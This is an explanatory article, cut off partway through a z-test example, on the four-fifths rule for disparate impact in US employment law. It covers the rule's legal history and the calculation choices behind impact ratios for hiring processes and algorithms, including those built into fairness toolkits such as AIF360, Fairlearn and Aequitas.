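# The 80 percent rule for disparate impact and Feldman and colleagues' method for certifying algorithms

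## Disparate impact in US law and the origin of the 80 percent figure

The 80 percent rule, or four-fifths rule, is a rule of thumb from US employment law. A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates that an employer selects. Under the rule, a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate counts as evidence that the selection procedure disadvantages that group. California published the figure in 1972, and four federal agencies adopted a version of it in 1978. In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Feldman and colleagues turned the rule into a formula for algorithms.

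Suppose 80 white and 40 Black people apply to one employer, who hires 48 of the white applicants and 12 of the Black applicants. A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates who receive the favourable outcome, so the rates are 60 percent (48/80) and 30 percent (12/40). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.5, well below 0.8. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the main federal statute on job discrimination, and its partner agencies used these numbers in their *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979). They concluded that such a gap usually indicates adverse impact, meaning a substantially different selection rate that disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group.

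Race is the protected attribute in this example, meaning a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. The impact ratio is calculated the same way whether the employer chose people by interview, written test or software. Computer scientists would call the software a classifier, which is a rule, usually learned from data, that assigns each person to a category such as "hire" or "reject". The ratio does not identify the cause of the gap. The gap may exist because the employer rejected Black applicants on purpose, because it used a test unrelated to the job, or because it used a test that identifies people who can do the work. US law treats these situations differently, and the impact ratio is relevant to only one part of the inquiry.

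### Griggs v. Duke Power

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer's neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group is unlawful unless the employer can justify it. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in a case against Duke Power, which employed 95 people at its Dan River power station in Draper, North Carolina, when the suit began. Fourteen of them were Black. Until 1965 the company had let Black employees work only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments.

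Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlaws employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, took effect on 2 July 1965. That year the company dropped its explicit bar and began to require a high school diploma for transfers out of Labor. From the day Title VII took effect, new employees also had to pass two aptitude tests to enter any department except Labor. Two months later the company let existing employees without a diploma qualify for a transfer by passing two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. It set the pass marks near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

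The court of appeals found no discriminatory purpose behind these requirements and upheld them, but the Supreme Court reversed in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for all eight participating justices, held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", whatever the employer intended. He wrote that "the touchstone is business necessity", meaning that a practice that excludes Black workers is illegal unless the employer can show that it relates to job performance.

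Duke Power could not show this. A vice-president testified that the company had expected the requirements to improve the general quality of its workforce, but nobody had meaningfully studied whether they would. White employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to perform satisfactorily and win promotions without a diploma.

The statistics in the case were rough. Burger cited census figures showing that 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12 percent of Black men. He also cited an earlier EEOC decision in which 58 percent of white candidates and 6 percent of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two used at Dan River. The impact ratios are about 0.35 and 0.10. Neither pair of figures describes the people who sought jobs at the plant, but the gaps were so wide that the Court did not need more precise figures. Burger wrote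 only of requirements that disqualify Black applicants "at a substantially higher rate", and did not say how much higher the rate had to be.

The plant's history also illustrates disparate treatment, the other main form of discrimination in US law. Duke Power treated people differently because of their race when it confined Black workers to the Labor Department. The diploma rule applied to everyone, so the workers who challenged it had to rely on its effects. In its 2023 guidance on hiring software, the EEOC also reserved "disparate treatment" for intentional discrimination, but it used "disparate impact" and "adverse impact" interchangeably. Distinguishing them is more useful here. Adverse impact is the disparity itself, which an impact ratio can measure, and disparate impact is the legal doctrine, of which the disparity is one element.

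### The three steps of a claim

A plaintiff bringing a disparate impact claim first makes a prima facie case by showing, usually with statistics, that a practice screens out a protected group disproportionately. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, another practice that would serve the employer's purpose with less adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, stress that the statistics are only the first step. A disparity gives the court a reason to make the employer explain the practice, and the court may accept the explanation.

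Suppose the employer who hired 48 white and 12 Black applicants had relied on a typing test. The impact ratio would be 0.5 whatever the jobs were, but the legal outcome could differ. The employer could defend the test fairly easily if the jobs were for typists, because it samples the work, but would probably fail if they were for warehouse staff. Even with typists, the plaintiff might win if a different typing test found equally capable people while rejecting fewer Black applicants.

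For two decades this structure rested on the courts' reading of Title VII. In 1989 the Supreme Court made the employer's defence easier in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, and Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the statute. Under the amended text, the plaintiff must demonstrate that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff may also prevail by showing an alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Congress put no percentage in the Act and did not enact the federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), an association of personnel managers, lists the belief that those guidelines became law in 1991 as a common misconception.

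### Where the number came from

After *Griggs*, an employer had to prove that a test was related to the job only if the test had a substantial adverse effect. Courts were inconsistent about how large an effect had to be to count as substantial. APA Division 14, the industrial psychologists' division of the American Psychological Association, collected the decisions in a brief to the Supreme Court in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a case about the entrance test for the District of Columbia police. One federal appeals court had found a disparity of 5.3 percent against 2.23 percent large enough. Another had found 4.27 percent against 2.01 percent too small, though the two disparities are nearly the same in relative terms.

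The psychologists cared because they were the ones who validated selection procedures, which meant producing evidence that a procedure relates to performance on the job. Division 14 estimated that only 200 to 300 people in the country were both qualified and available to do this work. It cited testimony from the EEOC's senior industrial psychologist, who knew of only three or four studies of one standard type (comparing test scores with later job performance) that met every requirement of the agency's 1970 guidelines. He knew the cost of only one, which was about $400,000 for a sample of some 200 bus drivers. With so few people able to do the work, employers needed some way of deciding which procedures to validate first.

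In 1971 California's Fair Employment Practices Commission appointed a Technical Advisory Committee on Testing to update its guidelines on employee selection. The state published the committee's guidelines in October 1972. Thomas (2009), in *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule*, describes the committee as a panel of 32 professionals and the guidelines as the first government document to mention the 80 percent rule. The committee was reluctant to give employers a third set of rules on top of two similar federal ones, so it mostly added interpretation to the federal text. It interpreted the federal term "discrimination" to mean a substantial adverse effect.

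California's definition of adverse effect differed from the rule as people now know it. Adverse effect existed only if the difference between the rejection rates of the protected group and the remaining candidates was statistically significant at the .05 level, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty if the procedure treated both groups alike. The 80 percent figure was an exemption for cases where the protected group's acceptance rate was at least 80 percent of the remaining group's. In those cases there was no adverse effect, however significant the difference. A ratio of 0.7 therefore did not establish adverse effect unless the difference was also statistically significant.

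There is little evidence about why the committee chose 80 percent rather than 75 or 90. Its definition, which Division 14 reprinted in full, gives no reason for the number, and the federal agencies gave none when they adopted it. Psychologists have since explained the use of a ratio by saying that many of the people who would apply it could not have handled a significance test. That is a plausible reason to want simple arithmetic, but it does not fit well with a definition that also required significance at the .05 level, and it does not explain the choice of 80 percent.

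In July 1974 the Labor Department office that supervised federal contractors endorsed the 80 percent definition in a memorandum, and by the time of Division 14's brief a modified version was in a draft of proposed uniform federal guidelines. The agencies took longer to agree on the rest of the guidelines. They recount this history in the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*. The EEOC issued its first testing guidelines in 1966, and the Labor Department followed with rules for contractors in 1968. Under both, an employer's intent was irrelevant, a position the Supreme Court confirmed in *Griggs*. But the EEOC then disagreed with the Departments of Justice and Labor and the Civil Service Commission, which managed federal hiring, and by the end of 1976 the government had two sets of guidelines in force.

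The Carter administration pressed the agencies to settle. They reached an initial agreement in the autumn of 1977, published a draft that December, received comments from more than 200 organisations and individuals, and held a public hearing in April 1978. On 25 August 1978 all four adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Computer scientists later took up the rule as worded in the Guidelines, from which the federal government has since withdrawn.

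### Section 4D, clause by clause

The rule appears in section 4D, which the EEOC (1978) published among its regulations. If the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group was less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, federal enforcement agencies would "generally" regard this as evidence of adverse impact. They would generally not regard a rate above four-fifths that way. In 1972, California had compared a protected group with all the remaining candidates, whereas the federal agencies compared each group with the one that had the highest selection rate. Section 4D does not cover a ratio of exactly four-fifths, but a worked example in the EEOC's 1979 answers, with Hispanic applicants hired at 48 percent and white applicants at 60 percent, treats it as a pass.

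The agencies then listed circumstances in which a smaller difference, one that leaves the ratio above 0.8, could still amount to adverse impact. One is when the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Their example was an employer who rejects anyone with an arrest record, a policy they assumed would disqualify 10 percent of Hispanic people nationwide and 4 percent of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are then 90 and 96 percent, and the ratio is about 0.94, well above the 0.8 threshold. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is large enough to rule out chance and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. Under California's definition, the same policy would have been exempt. The example also shows that when nearly everyone passes, one group can fail at several times the rate of another while the ratio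 of pass rates stays close to 1.

A smaller difference could also count if the employer's own actions had disproportionately discouraged applicants on grounds of race, sex or ethnic group. Selection rates leave out people who never apply. Suppose a firm has such a poor reputation among women that only five apply. If it hires one of them and 20 of 100 male applicants, both selection rates are 20 percent and their ratio is 1. The agencies saw that, without this clause, an employer could escape scrutiny because of its own discrimination.

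A ratio below 0.8 might not amount to adverse impact if the difference was based on small numbers and was not statistically significant. In one of the agencies' examples, an employer hires three of 20 men and one of ten women. The rates are 15 and 10 percent, for a ratio of 0.67, but four hires are too few to support a conclusion. In another example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and three of 20 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black rate would have been 20 percent and the white rate just under 19. The agencies thought it generally inappropriate to act where a single different choice would shift the adverse impact from one group to the other.

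The agencies made a similar allowance for special recruiting that makes the pool of minority or female candidates atypical. Suppose a firm hires 20 of 100 men and 10 of 50 women, so the ratio of their selection rates is 1. It then runs a campaign that brings in 50 more women, many with less experience, and hires two of these new applicants. Women now have 12 jobs instead of 10, but their selection rate has dropped to 12 percent and the ratio to 0.6. If the agencies applied the rule mechanically, the firm would be exposed to enforcement because it tried to reach more women.

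Under the end of Section 4D, if an employer's figures suggested adverse impact but were too small to be reliable, the agencies could look at the procedure's results over a longer period, or at its results when others had used it in the same way in similar circumstances. If an employer had not kept the required records, and a group was underrepresented in a job compared with its share of the relevant labour market, the agencies could infer adverse impact from the missing data.

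### A rule for deciding where to look

Employers and civil rights groups both objected to the four-fifths rule while the agencies were drafting it. Some employers and professionals wanted a test of statistical significance as the basic standard, while some civil rights groups thought the rule would permit a certain amount of unlawful discrimination. The EEOC and its partner agencies replied to the employers that most of them do not hire or promote enough people in most jobs for significance tests to be very useful. They added in 1979 that even a large real difference between groups will probably fail to reach significance in a small sample, so an agency that relied on such tests would miss a good deal of discrimination by small employers. The argument has some force, but small samples also produce low ratios by chance. The agencies dealt with that problem through the exceptions in section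 4D, which rely on case-by-case judgement.

The agencies replied to the civil rights groups that the rule was never a definition of discrimination. In the EEOC's 1979 questions and answers, they denied that the Guidelines would tolerate up to 20 percent discrimination. They explained that the rule concerns only adverse impact, that unlawful discrimination may exist whatever the difference in selection rates, and that the ratio supplies "a numerical basis for drawing an initial inference" and for requiring more information. In the same document, they also described the rule as a practical way to keep enforcement staff focused on serious discrepancies in hiring and promotion.

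The Guidelines did not require an employer to validate a selection procedure that had no adverse impact. If the procedure did have an adverse impact, the employer could either produce evidence of its validity or change it until the impact was gone. Under section 4C, which the agencies called the "bottom line" provision, investigators would look first at the whole selection process for a job, and would usually not examine its separate stages if the overall figures were acceptable. The agencies argued that with so many employers whose overall results were exclusionary, it made little sense to spend government time on the others. A person rejected at one stage of an otherwise acceptable process could still file a charge with the EEOC and go on to court.

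Although the figure was meant for setting priorities, it strongly affected employers. Validation was expensive and a ratio is easy to calculate, so employers had good reason to stay above 0.8, and Raghavan and Kim describe how it became a focal point for that reason. The courts were more cautious. In 1988 the Supreme Court noted that the rule had been criticized on technical grounds and had "not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". Judges have accepted ratios below four-fifths as enough for a prima facie case in some suits but not in others, particularly where the samples were small, and a ratio above four-fifths has not automatically cleared an employer.

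## Calculating the ratio for a hiring process or an algorithm

The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, which collects the agencies' answers from 1979 and 1980, sets out four steps for calculating an impact ratio: calculate each group's selection rate, find the group with the highest rate, divide each group's rate by that one, and check whether any result is below four-fifths. Someone must first decide which outcome is favourable, who counts as a candidate, and how to sort the candidates into groups. Employers, auditors and software developers make these choices differently, and the same records can pass or fail depending on those choices.

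### The favourable outcome

The favourable outcome is usually obvious in hiring, but it may not be for an algorithm. Software that predicts fraud or loan defaults often assigns the label 1 to the people it flags, so the favourable outcome is 0. An analyst who overlooks this will compare rejection rates instead of selection rates.

Suppose a background check clears 98 percent of white applicants and 90 percent of Black applicants. The ratio of selection rates is 0.92, comfortably above the 0.8 threshold, but Black applicants are five times as likely to fail the check (10 percent against 2). The agencies' arrest-record example shows the same pattern. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that comparing failure rates instead of pass rates produces a different metric. Inverting one ratio does not give the other, since the inverse of 0.92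 is 1.09, not 5.

If the highest group's pass rate is 98 percent, another group's rate can fall to 78.4 percent before the ratio drops below 0.8. At that point, its members fail almost eleven times as often as the highest group's. The rule is much stricter when few people are selected. An employer who takes 3 percent of one group and 2 percent of another has a ratio of 0.67, although the rates differ by only one percentage point.

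The simplest alternative to the ratio is to subtract one rate from the other. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, a 2026 paper on software that screens job applications, defines this "statistical parity difference" alongside the ratio. Another alternative is the odds ratio, which divides one group's odds of selection by the other's. A group's odds of selection are its selection rate divided by its rejection rate. The table applies all of these measures to the two examples above and to the employer in the agencies' own example, who hired 60 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants.

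| Selection rates | Impact ratio | Ratio of rejection rates | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 98% | 0.92 | 5.00 | 8 points | 0.18 |
| 30% and 60% | 0.50 | 1.75 | 30 points | 0.29 |
| 2% and 3% | 0.67 | 1.01 | 1 point | 0.66 |

Under all these measures, perfect equality means equal selection rates. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) gives equal selection rates as the exact criterion and describes the ratio test as a relaxed version, usually with a slack of 0.2 to match the four-fifths rule. When the rates are unequal, the measures don't all rank the same case as worst. The impact ratio and the difference both rank the 30 and 60 percent employer as worst, but they order the other two cases differently. The odds ratio ranks the background check as worst.

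Swapping the two outcomes only inverts the odds ratio, so the strength of the disparity does not depend on which outcome the analyst treats as favourable. However, people misread the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. Black applicants were 92 percent as likely to pass the background check, even though the odds ratio was 0.18. If an audit reports the number of candidates and the number selected in each group, readers can calculate any of these measures.

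### Who counts as a candidate

The agencies defined an applicant as someone who has expressed interest in being considered, on a form or orally. Anyone who withdraws, formally or informally, no longer counts as an applicant in the adverse impact calculation.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer hires 30 of the men and 21 of the women. The ratio is 0.70. If 20 of the women withdrew after the first interview and are left out of the count, the women's selection rate becomes 21 out of 80, about 26 percent, and the ratio rises to 0.88. Whether that figure is fairer depends on why the women left, since they may have found better jobs or the interviewer may have discouraged them. The agencies warned that an employer might have to justify standards that discourage one group disproportionately, and they asked employers to keep records of people who were candidates at any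 stage. With those records, an investigator can calculate the ratio both ways.

For an algorithm, the candidates are usually the rows of a data set, which may include only applications that passed an earlier filter. If a keyword search has already discarded half the applications, a ratio calculated on the rest doesn't include the search's effect. The rows may also not be real applicants. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate when they make decisions, uses synthetic profiles with names that suggest a person's group. It is therefore a screen to run before deployment, while a compliance audit needs data on the people who actually applied.

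Combining candidates for different jobs can also change the answer. Suppose a firm is hiring for a warehouse, where it takes most applicants, and for an office, where it takes few:

| | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 48 of 80 (60%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Office | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 80 (11%) |
| Both jobs | 50 of 100 (50%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |

Women do slightly better than men in each job, but the combined figures give a ratio of 0.44 because most of the women applied for the job that was harder to get. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subset of the data disappears or reverses in the total. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, illustrates it with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted a larger share of men than of women overall, but only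 four of 85 departments showed a bias against women, and six showed a bias against men. Women tended to apply to the more competitive departments.

Pooling can also hide a disparity. If the firm had hired 12 of 20 men and 34 of 80 women for the warehouse, and 8 of 80 men and 1 of 20 women for the office, women would have had a lower hiring rate than men in both jobs. But their combined rate would have been 35 percent, compared with 20 percent for men.

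The agencies asked employers to make a determination for each job. An employer who used one test in the same way for several jobs could assess it on the combined results, provided that the employer also examined how it then assigned people to those jobs. That condition matters because a job-by-job comparison assumes that candidates chose where to apply. If the firm's recruiters had steered women towards office jobs, the figures for each job would look fine, and only the pooled figure would be informative.

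### Sorting people into groups

The Guidelines called for records by sex and by five racial and ethnic categories: Black, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic, and non-Hispanic white. The agencies wanted annual determinations only for groups that made up at least 2 percent of the local labour force or the relevant workforce or, for hiring, more than 2 percent of applicants.

Merging groups can hide the low selection rate of one of them. Suppose an employer selects 100 of 200 candidates from group A (50 percent), 42 of 100 from group B (42 percent) and 30 of 50 from group C (60 percent). An analyst who wants a two-way comparison might combine B and C. The employer selected 72 of those 150 candidates, or 48 percent, which is 0.96 of A's rate. This ratio is close to 1 only because C's high rate offsets B's low one.

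Splitting applicants into smaller groups can reveal a disparity that doesn't show up in broader ones. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the employer hires 50 of the white men, 60 of the white women, 60 of the Black men and 40 of the Black women. The employer has hired 55 percent of men and 50 percent of women, and 55 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants. Both ratios are 0.91, but the hiring rate for Black women is 0.67 of the rate for white women or Black men.

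The agencies did not require employers to compare subgroups like these. They reasoned that a neutral and objective procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have an adverse impact on a subgroup, but they added that an apparent exclusion of a subgroup might suggest discrimination. The example shows that a procedure can have no adverse impact by race or by sex and still have one on a subgroup.

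Checking every subgroup can make a process fail the 80 percent rule even if it passes for the larger groups. A group's selection rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates, so splitting it can never lower the highest rate or raise the lowest one, and the worst ratio in the table either falls or stays the same. The subgroups are also smaller, and Fairlearn warns that checking more of them makes it more likely that one will fail by chance.

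### Choosing the comparison group

A group's selection rate is easy to confuse with its share of all the people selected. Group C received 30 of the 172 places in the example, or 17 percent, but it had the highest selection rate.

Group B's rate of 42 percent is 0.84 times group A's rate and 0.70 times group C's. An analyst who uses the largest group, A, as the benchmark will report that B passes. The Guidelines require comparison with the group that has the highest rate, C, so B fails and A passes with a ratio of 0.83.

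The change of benchmark entered computer science with the first formal version of the rule. In the definition by Feldman and colleagues, which Watkins and colleagues quote, $X$ is the protected attribute, $C$ is the decision, and a data set has disparate impact if

$$\frac{\Pr(C=\text{YES} \mid X=0)}{\Pr(C=\text{YES} \mid X=1)} \le 0.8$$

Feldman and colleagues divide the protected group's selection rate by the majority's. They count a ratio of exactly 0.8 as disparate impact, though it passes in the agencies' worked example. A larger difference from the Guidelines is that the denominator is always the majority's rate, even when another group has a higher one. Watkins and colleagues object that this generalises the Guidelines only if the majority always has the highest rate. When a minority has the highest rate, its ratio to the majority is above 1, so the majority's disadvantage never produces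 a ratio below 0.8.

Recent papers still differ on which group's selection rate to use as the denominator. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* states the legal rule in terms of the highest selection rate of any group, but its formula divides the disadvantaged group's rate by the privileged group's. *AgentFairBench* uses the group with the highest selection rate as the benchmark, even if that group is not white men.

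For a data set with several groups, Watkins and colleagues suggest dividing every group's rate by the highest rate and reporting the smallest result. This follows the Guidelines closely, but the highest rate may belong to a very small group. In a pool of 40 applicants, a group with one member makes up 2.5 percent, which is above the agencies' minimum for applicants. If the employer hires that person, the group's selection rate is 100 percent, and every group with a rate below 80 percent fails. An analyst who finds a benchmark group this small should also report the comparison with the group that has the next-highest rate.

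### Several stages and the "bottom line"

Many employers select people in stages, such as an application form, a test and an interview. Suppose one group's pass rate is 0.90 of another's at the first stage, 0.90 at the second and 0.85 at the third. Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the process as a whole fails. A group's overall selection rate is the product of its pass rates at each stage, so the overall ratio is the product of the stage ratios, 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.69.

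This is a good reason to begin with the final result, as the agencies did under their "bottom line" policy. They counted every route into a job as part of the total process, so an employer who filled some posts by examination and others by promoting trainees had to count both together.

They usually left the separate stages alone when the total was acceptable, but they made two exceptions. The first was for a procedure that helped to preserve job assignments left over from earlier discrimination. Their example was an employer that had once kept Black workers in the labourers' department and now used a written examination to admit existing employees to skilled apprenticeships. Vigorous recruiting of Black school-leavers might balance the overall figures while the examination still held back the older workers. The second exception was for requirements that courts had already found unrelated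 to the job in similar circumstances, such as a minimum height or the absence of an arrest record.

The policy governed which cases the agencies would bring, and they acknowledged that it was not a rule of law. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the majority refused to let an employer use it as a defence. The case concerned promotions to supervisor in Connecticut's welfare department. Candidates who failed an initial written examination could go no further. The state's lawyer gave the figures at oral argument, and they appear in the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut et al. v. Winnie Teal et al* (1982).

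| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the examination | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, as a share of those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, as a share of all who took it | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The examination failed the four-fifths rule, but the state ultimately promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white ones. The white promotion rate was 0.59 times the Black rate. Four Black employees who had failed the examination sued. The state made the promotions after they sued but before the trial, and argued that the final result was a complete defence.

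Its lawyer told the justices that they should focus on the end result, because Congress had wanted to open skilled jobs to Black workers in sufficient numbers. One justice asked whether the same reasoning would protect a test with a pass mark of 75 for Black candidates and 65 for white candidates if the final figures were equal. The lawyer said it would not, because that discrimination would be intentional.

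Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, held that the final figures did not prevent the employees from making a prima facie case or give the state a defence to one. Title VII forbids an employer to classify employees in a way that deprives "any individual" of opportunities because of race. Promoting other Black candidates did not help those the examination had excluded. The state could still win by showing that the examination measured skills related to a supervisor's work. Four justices dissented, including Chief Justice Burger, who had written the opinion in *Griggs*.

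*Teal* concerned a pass-fail barrier, and Justice Lewis Powell suggested in dissent that the bottom-line defence might survive where an employer combines several measures and no single one can eliminate a candidate. *Appearance justice and bottom line defense*, a legal commentary on the case, argues for reading the decision that way. On that reading, the defence might still apply if a manager weighs a model's score together with references and an interview. But if the software automatically rejects everyone below a certain score, it works like Connecticut's examination, and the employer needs to calculate the ratio for that stage separately, whatever the final hiring figures are.

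### Missing and inferred group labels

The table for *Teal* leaves out some of the 329 employees who took the examination, because the state had identified only 314 of them by race. If the other 15 had all been Black candidates who passed, the Black pass rate would have been 41 out of 63 and the ratio 0.82. If they had all been Black candidates who failed, the ratio would have been 0.52. Neither assumption is plausible, but missing labels for fewer than 5 percent of the candidates could in principle have changed the result. An auditor can calculate the highest and lowest possible ratios for any data set. If both are on the same side of 0.8, the missing labels do not affect the verdict.

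When there are no records of people's race or sex, an auditor may infer these from names or addresses. Mistakes usually make the groups' selection rates look more alike than they are. Suppose an employer selects 40 of 100 people in one group and 30 of 100 in another, for a ratio of 0.75, and the auditor mislabels 20 people from each group as members of the other. If the mistakes are unrelated to who was selected, the first labelled group will contain 32 selected people who belong there and 6 who do not, a total of 38. The second will contain 24 and 8, a total of 32, which raises the ratio to 0.84.

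Inferring race from names can also understate the selection rate for Black applicants. Black applicants with distinctively Black names may face more discrimination than those whose names an auditor would read as white. The inferred Black group would then consist mostly of the people who fared worst.

### Scores and cut-offs

Many selection tools produce a score, and someone then chooses the cut-off above which a candidate goes forward. Suppose the scores in two groups follow normal distributions, or bell curves, with a standard deviation of 1. The higher-scoring group has a mean of 0 and the other has a mean of −0.5. The two curves share about 80 percent of their area. If $\Phi(c)$ is the proportion of the higher group scoring below a cut-off $c$, then the impact ratio is

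$$\frac{1-\Phi(c+0.5)}{1-\Phi(c)}$$

because the lower group's scores are half a point further down. The table shows three cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Higher group selected | Lower group selected | Impact ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 93.3% | 84.1% | 0.90 | 9.2 points | 0.38 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 0.62 | 19.1 points | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 0.34 | 4.4 points | 0.33 |

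The candidates and their scores are the same in every row, but the ratio falls from a clear pass to well under half the threshold. An employer would fail the test if it selected less than about 81 percent of the group with the higher selection rate. The difference in rates is largest at the middle cut-off, and the odds ratio changes least.

A scoring model's impact ratio therefore depends on its cut-off. A vendor who reports one ratio has chosen a cut-off, and a customer with fewer vacancies will get a lower ratio from the same model if the scores are distributed like these. Connecticut's promotion procedure shows how the number of vacancies can change a cut-off. The department normally considered candidates from the top five score ranks for one vacancy, and from one more rank for each additional vacancy. With 46 vacancies and only 25 ranks of passing candidates, it could choose anyone who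 had passed. With five vacancies, it would have considered only the top nine ranks.

One solution is to calculate the ratio at every cut-off the employer might use. Aequitas, an open-source toolkit for auditing bias, has a setting for testing alternative cut-offs. New York City's rules for scored hiring tools instead use the median score as a standard cut-off and count the people who score above it.

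### What the software toolkits calculate

Analysts often get the ratio from a ready-made function, and the makers of the toolkits have built different choices into them. Three widely used ones are AIF360, which came from IBM, Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and Aequitas, from the University of Chicago. Here is what they give for the employer with groups A, B and C, if an analyst using AIF360 names A as the privileged group:

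| Toolkit | Comparison group | Result | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360 | A, named by the user | 0.96 for B and C together | None |
| Fairlearn | C, with the highest rate | 0.70, the lowest ratio | None |
| Aequitas | A, the largest group | 0.84 for B, 1.20 for C | 0.8 to 1.25, so both pass |

In AIF360, the `disparate_impact_ratio` function divides the unprivileged group's selection rate by the privileged group's, and it treats everyone outside the privileged group as one unprivileged group. If the analyst names C as privileged, the result drops from 0.96 to 0.79. By default, the function assumes that the label 1 marks both the privileged group and the positive outcome. On the background check, an analyst who used 1 to mean "rejected" would get 5, which would pass a test that flags only ratios below 0.8.

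If the user supplies only the true labels and no predictions, the function compares the base rates in the original data, which might be an employer's past hiring decisions. The ratio then describes those decisions and not the model. If nobody in the privileged group receives the positive outcome, the ratio would require dividing by zero, so by default the function returns 0 with a warning. A 0 normally means that nobody in the unprivileged group received the positive outcome, but in this case everyone who received it may belong to that group. The function applies no threshold, although Watkins and colleagues found one equivalent to the 0.8 to 1.25 range in an AIF360 tutorial in 2022.

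Fairlearn divides the lowest group's selection rate by the highest group's, which is the closest of the three to the Guidelines' calculation. The function returns only the ratio, so a user has to check the separate rates to see that group B has the lowest rate in the 0.70 result. It also has no default threshold, and Fairlearn's guide warns against applying the four-fifths rule outside US employment law.

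Aequitas' *Understanding Output* explains that the tool labels a group "fair" if its ratio to the reference group is between 0.8 and 1.25, the upper limit being 1 divided by 0.8. This range catches a disparity in either direction when there are two groups, but it can miss one when there are three, because each group is compared only with the reference. One group could be at 0.8 and another at 1.25, and both would pass although the ratio between them is 0.64. A user can choose a different reference group, but the option that picks one based on results selects the group with the lowest value. For selection rates, the Guidelines instead use the group with the highest rate as the benchmark.

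The names of the measures can also be confusing. Aequitas uses "predicted prevalence" for the proportion of a group that the model selects and "predicted positive rate" for the group's share of everyone selected. *Source code for src.aequitas.fairness* (Ghani, Saleiro and Hinkson, 2018) compares predicted prevalence in its "Impact Parity" test and predicted positive rate in its "Statistical Parity" test. Elsewhere, statistical parity normally means equal selection rates. In the example, C would fail Aequitas's Statistical Parity test with a ratio of 0.30, because it received 30 places to A's 100, even though its candidates were the most likely to succeed.

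The threshold is also easy to set incorrectly. In the online guide, τ is the permitted shortfall, 20 percent, but in the code of Ghani and colleagues it is the lower limit, 0.8. Both give a range of 0.8 to 1.25. A user who copied 0.2 from the guide into the code would get a range of 0.2 to 5, and almost any model would pass. By default, the code also applies the 0.8 to 1.25 range to error rates, such as the proportion of unqualified people whom a model wrongly selects. The four-fifths rule in the Guidelines covers only selection rates, so a "fair" result on error rates does not show that a model meets the rule.

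## Deciding whether a low ratio could be chance

The impact ratio does not reflect how many people were involved. An employer who selects 20 of 50 men and 15 of 50 women has rates of 40 and 30 percent and a ratio of 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. With one more woman and one fewer man selected, the ratio would have been 0.84 and the employer would have passed. A larger employer who selects 2,500 of 5,000 men and 2,250 of 5,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.90, although it would have to select 125 more women and 125 fewer men to make the rates equal. Chance could easily produce the first employer's gap but is a very poor explanation for the second's.

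### The z test and an interval for the ratio

The usual check is the two-proportion z test. The analyst assumes that the procedure gives both groups the same chance of selection, and works out how large a gap would normally arise by luck in samples of this size. If the employer selects $x_1$ of $n_1$ people in one group and $x_2$ of $n_2$ in the other, the selection rates are $p_1=x_1/n_1$ and $p_2=x_2/n_2$, and the overall rate is $p=(x_1+x_2)/(n_1+n_2)$. Then

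$$z=\frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the standard error, the typical size of a chance gap. For the smaller employer the overall rate is 35/100, so

$$z=\frac{0.40-0.30}{\sqrt{0.35\times0.65\times\left(\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{50}\right)}}=\frac{0.10}{0.0954}\approx1.05$$

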